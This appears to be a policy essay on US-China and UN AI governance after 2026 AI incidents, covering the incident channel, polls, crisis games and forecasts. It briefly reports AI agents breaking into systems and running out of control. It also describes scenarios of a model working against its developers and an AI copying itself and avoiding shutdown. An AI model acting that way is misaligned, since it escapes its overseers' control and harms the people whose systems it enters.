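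Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Britain and France also wanted international action. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," so he wanted the Council to limit itself to sharing best practices.

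The UN Security Council session ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. In 2001, the Council imposed counterterrorism duties on every state only 17 days after the September 11 attacks, but no permanent member objected then. This time the United States, which has a veto, objected.

### What the two governments wrote

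The White House published its account of Xi's visit late on 25 September, and China's State Council followed the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two accounts contain nearly identical commitments to a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

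The two sides also described the technology differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text kept "AI", and Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is minor, but governments that give different accounts of what they agreed to call the technology may also disagree about what counts as a serious incident.

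AI was a minor part of Xi's visit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI agreement as one of eight outcomes, along with tariff cuts and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. Separately from the eight, the two countries' armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum could be more useful than the AI agreement if a military AI system fires by mistake.

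### What the channel leaves open

The published commitment on the incident channel is one sentence long. The two governments agreed to set up the channel, but neither publicly promised to send anything through it. Under the 1963 hotline memorandum, by contrast, each side had to keep its equipment working and pass messages promptly to its leader.

Nobody has published a definition of an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet does not contain one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the governments had still not disclosed who would staff the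 channel, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do after receiving one.

At the trade talks before the September summit, Bessent's side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. He has also suggested that the dialogue could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to private groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). But these are one side's descriptions of what it hopes to discuss.

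The missing threshold could lead governments to misread an incident. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one government might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese bank during a test. A call from Washington within the hour may be reassuring, but one made three weeks later, after Chinese investigators have found the intruders, may look like an excuse. The published text would allow either call, or no call at all.

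A government also can't report an incident to other governments if its companies haven't told it about the incident. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June, and the Australian prime minister did not announce it until 23 September. An incident channel between governments therefore depends on companies reporting quickly to their own governments, but the White House accord with AI companies carries no legal penalties.

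Each side's choice of staff will show how seriously it takes the work. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the earlier AI talks. In 2026 the treasury secretary negotiated the channel alongside tariffs. He can get an agreement signed at a summit, but his department doesn't test AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

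### The understanding of November

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent set out a somewhat fuller agenda in a speech in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects.

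Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He then said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might cover only the order to start a campaign.

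VOA reported that the understanding does not appear in any statement released after the talks, so no written text shows which he meant. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version, but it is a general wish and doesn't mention the armed forces.

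Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden on human control of nuclear weapons was better documented, appearing in both a White House statement and an official Chinese summary (Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*). The 2026 understanding covers more weapons, but the evidence for it is one official's television interview. The understanding may still influence what commanders do, but neither government could easily hold the other to it.

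Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their enemies. He expects that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure will rely on AI recommendations and deadly mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would prefer governments to work through realistic scenarios first.

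### What was planned before July

Most of this diplomacy did not depend on the Hugging Face attack, because it was planned before the attack was disclosed. The AI dialogue dates from Trump's visit to Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May, 58 days before the disclosure (People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent was already calling planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the Beijing summit's three most important achievements. The September summit was also already planned. Asia Times (2026) reported in May that Trump had invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, and The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the same week says the two countries will support each other as hosts of the autumn's APEC and G20 summits.

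The incidents are more likely to have influenced the alert channel than anything else the governments agreed. In May the governments had announced only a dialogue. On 9 September, eight weeks after the disclosure, Heritage Foundation (2026) still expected the Washington summit to be a "maintenance check" on the May commitments, with few major announcements. The alert channel then came up at the trade talks and, within a week, appeared in both governments' texts.

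The July attack is not the only possible explanation for the emergency channel between the United States and China. The two governments had already discussed one in May because of Anthropic's Mythos model. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which proposed a voluntary arrangement without enforceable commitments, was online by 11 July, five days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The policy was ready, the meeting was arranged, and the attack probably gave ministers a reason to choose this policy, which fits the pattern Kingdon described. The channel might also have come out of the September summit without the attack, and nothing public rules that out.

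By late autumn attention had shifted, and the news around the Shenzhen meeting was about the new chip restrictions and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the meeting, although the Chinese account included a pledge of more cooperation on AI. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for the round of talks due that month. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had understood the promised talks to be the leaders' own meeting.

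Ambition is harder to judge, but it seems to have stayed low throughout rather than faded. Bessent listed more subjects in November than the published agenda had in September. But 117 days after the disclosure, he still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Five months after Chernobyl, negotiators had finished and adopted two conventions.

### Proposals that went further

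Others asked for much more. On 16 September, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. On 25 September, a coalition of scientists, legislators and campaigners met alongside the UN General Assembly and asked for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms, citing the summer's break-ins (El Cronista). In late November, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, though the company itself judges how much that is.

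These proposals would regulate, inspect or stop separate programmes, not merge them. Inspections backed by the power to shut programmes down would come closest to what an international AI monopoly needs, since a monopoly also has to find and close its competitors. The national leaders who did launch an initiative that week, including Emmanuel Macron and Pedro Sánchez, wanted to shield children from algorithms.

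The United States objected to any authority above the state. Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Before Xi's visit, he had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same position (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). He has also dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, so the incidents have not convinced him of the danger, whatever his officials think.

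Beijing, by contrast, says it wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, and it objects mainly to American restrictions on technology. Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026) quotes the Chinese ministry's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should use their respective strengths rather than put up barriers against each other. China risks little by supporting a UN role while the United States blocks that role, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept inspectors in China. Still, the two countries' objections make pooling harder, because a joint project would require the American government to accept an international authority and share its best technology with China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the American government was tightening its controls on chips.

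### A first step or a substitute

The autumn's results are at the very bottom of the scale from incident channel to full monopoly. By mid-November there was no public sign that the channel, the weakest arrangement on the scale, was working. Exchanging methods for testing models would move the two countries slightly towards shared safety research. A rule about human involvement in military operations doesn't belong on the scale, because it limits how armies use AI and not how it is developed.

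The channel probably did little to displace stronger measures, because the United States opposed any global body and no stronger agreement was close to passing in September. Critics could still call it a substitute for such measures, and some American statements support them. Kratsios insisted that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which limits in advance what it can lead to. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Officials can therefore point to cooperation while they continue to race.

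The case for a first step is that small, regular contacts can survive where ambitious ones collapse. Two days before the Hugging Face disclosure, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended that the talks remain a modest exchange of technical practices and exclude export controls. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take as their model the maritime talks between the US and Chinese armed forces, and think such dialogues last when meetings are regular and the subject stays narrow. But keeping a dialogue narrow so that it lasts also excludes verification and ownership, which any larger agreement would have to settle.

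The recent record is discouraging too. Biden's national security adviser called the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons an important first step (KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024)). But the direct talks on AI safety that began that May had already stopped, in a freeze that lasted two years.

Geopolitechs observes that Beijing saw those earlier talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as with past climate dialogues. That makes them vulnerable to disputes over other issues. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled a meeting under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren recommend as a model. Governments can suspend an incident channel and reopen it later, but if a similar dispute led them to suspend a joint laboratory, they would have to decide at once who kept the AI models.

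## What polls, experiments, crisis games and forecasts show

The break-ins in summer 2026 seem to have barely changed American opinion about AI. Most people were already worried when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and about as many were worried in the autumn.

### Concern before and after the summer

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after the summer. Quinnipiac University did, asking whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Its report *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55 per cent of 1,397 adults interviewed by phone in March expected more harm. When Quinnipiac asked again on 24–27 September, the figure was 53 per cent of 1,202 adults, a difference well within the margin of error.

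Other surveys allow rougher comparisons. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October and repeated a question from August 2025. The full sample in August was 4,446 adults, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a separate Reuters/Ipsos series, which surveyed 1,277 adults in September. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) tracks how many people are angry about AI.

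| What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About the same in August 2025 | 62% in October 2026 |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
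| I am angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in August 2026 |

The largest shift that can be dated came before the break-ins, when the share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting more harm rose 11 points in under a year. The rise in anger could have happened at any point over a period of nearly two years. The three-point rise in the second Reuters/Ipsos series may be chance, and its August poll was already taken after the Hugging Face disclosure.

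These questions may also have missed a real change. Someone could be alarmed that AI agents had broken into a company and still not expect AI to harm their own daily life. The polls don't show whether people who were already worried came to care more.

Differences between polls can reflect how the questions were worded rather than a change in opinion. In October, 57 per cent of Americans told an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Nearly everyone in that poll chose either "good" or "bad". A few weeks earlier, Reuters/Ipsos had found only 39 per cent giving a negative answer, but half of its respondents chose neither a positive nor a negative one.

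Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary in the same way. In the October poll, 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 2,064 adults in a mid-September Politico survey saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.

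Even after a summer of AI agents running out of control, more respondents to a Quinnipiac poll worried about people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about agents acting on their own (33 per cent). If a government responded to the next incident by restricting access to the best models, it would be addressing the more common fear, misuse by people.

### Support for regulation and for slowing down

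Support for regulation had little room to grow. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published three days before the Hugging Face disclosure, found that 89 per cent of 1,690 adults wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

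Support for a pause depends on the other options a poll offers. Politico found 48 per cent for a pause and 31 per cent for carrying on. When Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, 47 per cent chose it, and only 30 per cent wanted development to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely.

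Polls find more support for a pause when they describe it favourably. A Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, published nine months before the attack, found that 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress described the Sanders and Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68 per cent supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. After a serious accident, an American president could probably get majority support for a temporary slowdown without having to persuade many people.

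Most people in the CBS News survey also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose in September, 73 per cent said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent said the opposite. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead. Competing with China also ranked fairly low among the government's tasks in an AP-NORC poll from late September. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

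### Support for international rules, treaties and joint development

Americans are less united about working with other countries. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. They split 51 per cent to 49, with six in ten Democrats favouring coordination and six in ten Republicans opposing it. No pollster seems to have repeated the question after the summer, so it is unclear whether the break-ins changed the balance.

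For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed respondents pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked which one they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied independently, so Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

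Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times as much as making it international. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Pooling would depend most on the United States and China, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The preference for international rules was stronger when the proposals concerned AI in war, which may help explain why leaders find it easy to agree on human control of weapons.

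All of this concerns regulation. Pollsters do not appear to have asked, before or after the summer, whether people would want their country to merge its frontier AI development with a rival's. The closest question came from the Future of Life Institute, which asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations and national regulators were among the most popular answers. But people could trust scientists to set the terms without wanting their country to develop AI jointly with China.

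An older poll question suggests that support for a joint project would depend heavily on wording. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,040 voters what the United States should do with its lead in AI. TIME reported that half wanted to use it to stop any country from building powerful AI, and 23 per cent wanted to race. Respondents could have read the first option as an international ban or as American dominance. Pollsters asking about a joint project would have to explain who would control it, and the answers would probably change with the explanation.

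### Experiments on AI failures and gradual change

AI incidents can build support for limits on the whole technology only if people generalise from one failure to other systems. Some experimental evidence suggests they do. In 13 studies published in 2023, with 3,724 participants, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung examined reactions to failures in public services such as the allocation of benefits. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and others read that a person had. Those who read about the algorithm were more inclined to expect a different algorithm to fail than the others were to expect a different person to fail. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are.

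If this holds for frontier AI, a company that blames its accident on one faulty model may struggle to convince the public. But these studies covered ordinary administrative failures, and participants judged them without hearing rival explanations from companies, officials and campaigners.

Gradual change is harder to notice. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) studied more than two billion American Twitter posts and found that people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly the previous two to eight years. They might adjust to AI failures in the same way, though weather directly affects everyone and most AI incidents do not.

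In experiments published in 2025, the psychologist Rachit Dubey and colleagues looked for ways to counter this. They showed people the climate record of a fictional town. One group saw a graph of winter temperatures, which rose slowly and unevenly. The other saw the same warming as a yes-or-no record of whether the town's lake had frozen each year. People who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change at about 7.5 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. The standardised effect across 799 participants was 0.40, conventionally considered small to medium, and data from real lakes gave a similar result. Follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no record made people see a sudden shift in a steady trend.

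The equivalent for AI might be to report each year whether any system had got out of its developer's control, instead of publishing a rising test score. But participants in Dubey's experiments judged how much the climate had affected a town, and nobody measured whether they would accept a costly policy months later. Companies and critics would also argue over what counted as losing control, which is harder to understand than a lake that stops freezing. And if the answer was "yes" every year, it would soon stop being news, as in the Lemoine effect.

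### What players do in crisis games

A few officials would make the first decisions in the days after a disaster, regardless of poll results. Crisis games give some idea of what such officials might do.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, teams represent governments and leading companies. They choose what to research and which policies to pursue, and facilitators decide what happens, partly by rolling dice. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games played over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements and struggled to make them last. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game dramatically. Good outcomes generally required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

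In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players act as the American president's senior security advisers. In a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", cyberattacks disrupt essential services before anyone knows whether a state, a group of criminals or an AI system acting alone is responsible. The players' preferred response depended heavily on which of these was responsible.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Players took roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership, company executives and the AI systems themselves. The published story's turning point is a near miss, when evidence leaks that a company's best model is working against its developers. In one ending, the Americans keep racing and humanity dies. In the hopeful ending, they slow down, and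 the government begins by moving most of the competing companies' computing power into a single American project.

The published accounts describe recurring patterns but don't give a reliable count of how often players chose cooperation, national control or attack. Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway, because the games' designers settle disputed questions in advance, such as how fast AI improves, whether a small lead is decisive and whether inspectors can catch cheating. If the first team to build superintelligence wins everything under the rules, players will tend to race for the same reason as the states in David Tan's model. Participants may also make bolder choices than real officials, who have to answer to voters, companies and armed forces. People who volunteer for an AI crisis game probably also take the danger more seriously than the average minister.

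Games are better at exposing gaps, such as an emergency in which nobody has the legal authority to act or a contact in Beijing to call. They could also test one of the main claims about policy windows, that preparation matters. Designers could give many groups the same emergency, give a randomly chosen half of them a draft treaty, and compare how much the two halves cooperated. This would isolate the effect of preparation, though only on behaviour inside the game.

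### What forecasters expect

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, tested how far new evidence would move people who disagree about AI. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with unusually good records. For about eight weeks they discussed the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. At the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

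The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The most useful was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics expected this to raise their estimate from about 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. They expected a series of escalating warning shots, ending in 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage, to raise it only to about 0.25 per cent.

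These numbers may not mean that even a terrible accident would leave sceptics unmoved. A sceptic might expect governments to respond strongly to such an accident, which would make a later catastrophe less likely. The increase to 1 per cent is tenfold, and many people would give up a great deal to avoid a 1 per cent chance of extinction. A government could support a treaty without becoming as worried as the first group. The participants were also predicting their own reactions, and there were only 22 of them, recruited because they disagreed.

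Much of the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics was about how quickly AI would change the world. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would lead to some very bad outcome within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. An accident in 2028 would provide little evidence about that longer-term question.

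The institute's earlier tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, asked about disasters that people might survive. Superforecasters gave a median 2.1 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.38 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. AI experts gave medians of 12 and 3 per cent. Both groups therefore thought that most AI catastrophes on this scale would leave survivors, which is evidence against the idea that the first big disaster would probably kill everyone. However, a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, and governments might be in no condition to negotiate after so many deaths.

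For smaller disasters, the best forecasts concern epidemics. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. By the time the study came out in July 2025, testers had found a model that matched such a team. The experts thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and adding safeguards to AI models would lower the risk to 0.4 per cent. States could adopt both measures without pooling AI development, so after such an epidemic they would have an obvious alternative to a joint project.

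Forecasts of what governments will do are much weaker. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, as officials grasped what the technology could do. The Super Intelligence Force does not yet fulfil that prediction, because it builds no models. In 2022 Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance of a "sane" government response, but he did not specify a joint project. Forecasting questions about whether the United States and China will sign an AI treaty also help little, because a short agreement on the incident channel might count.

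It would be more useful to ask forecasters how likely the two countries are to merge their frontier development within, say, three years of an AI disaster that kills 10,000 people, and how likely they are to do so in three years without one. The difference would show how much forecasters think a disaster would change the chance of a merger. There appears to be no published forecast of this kind.
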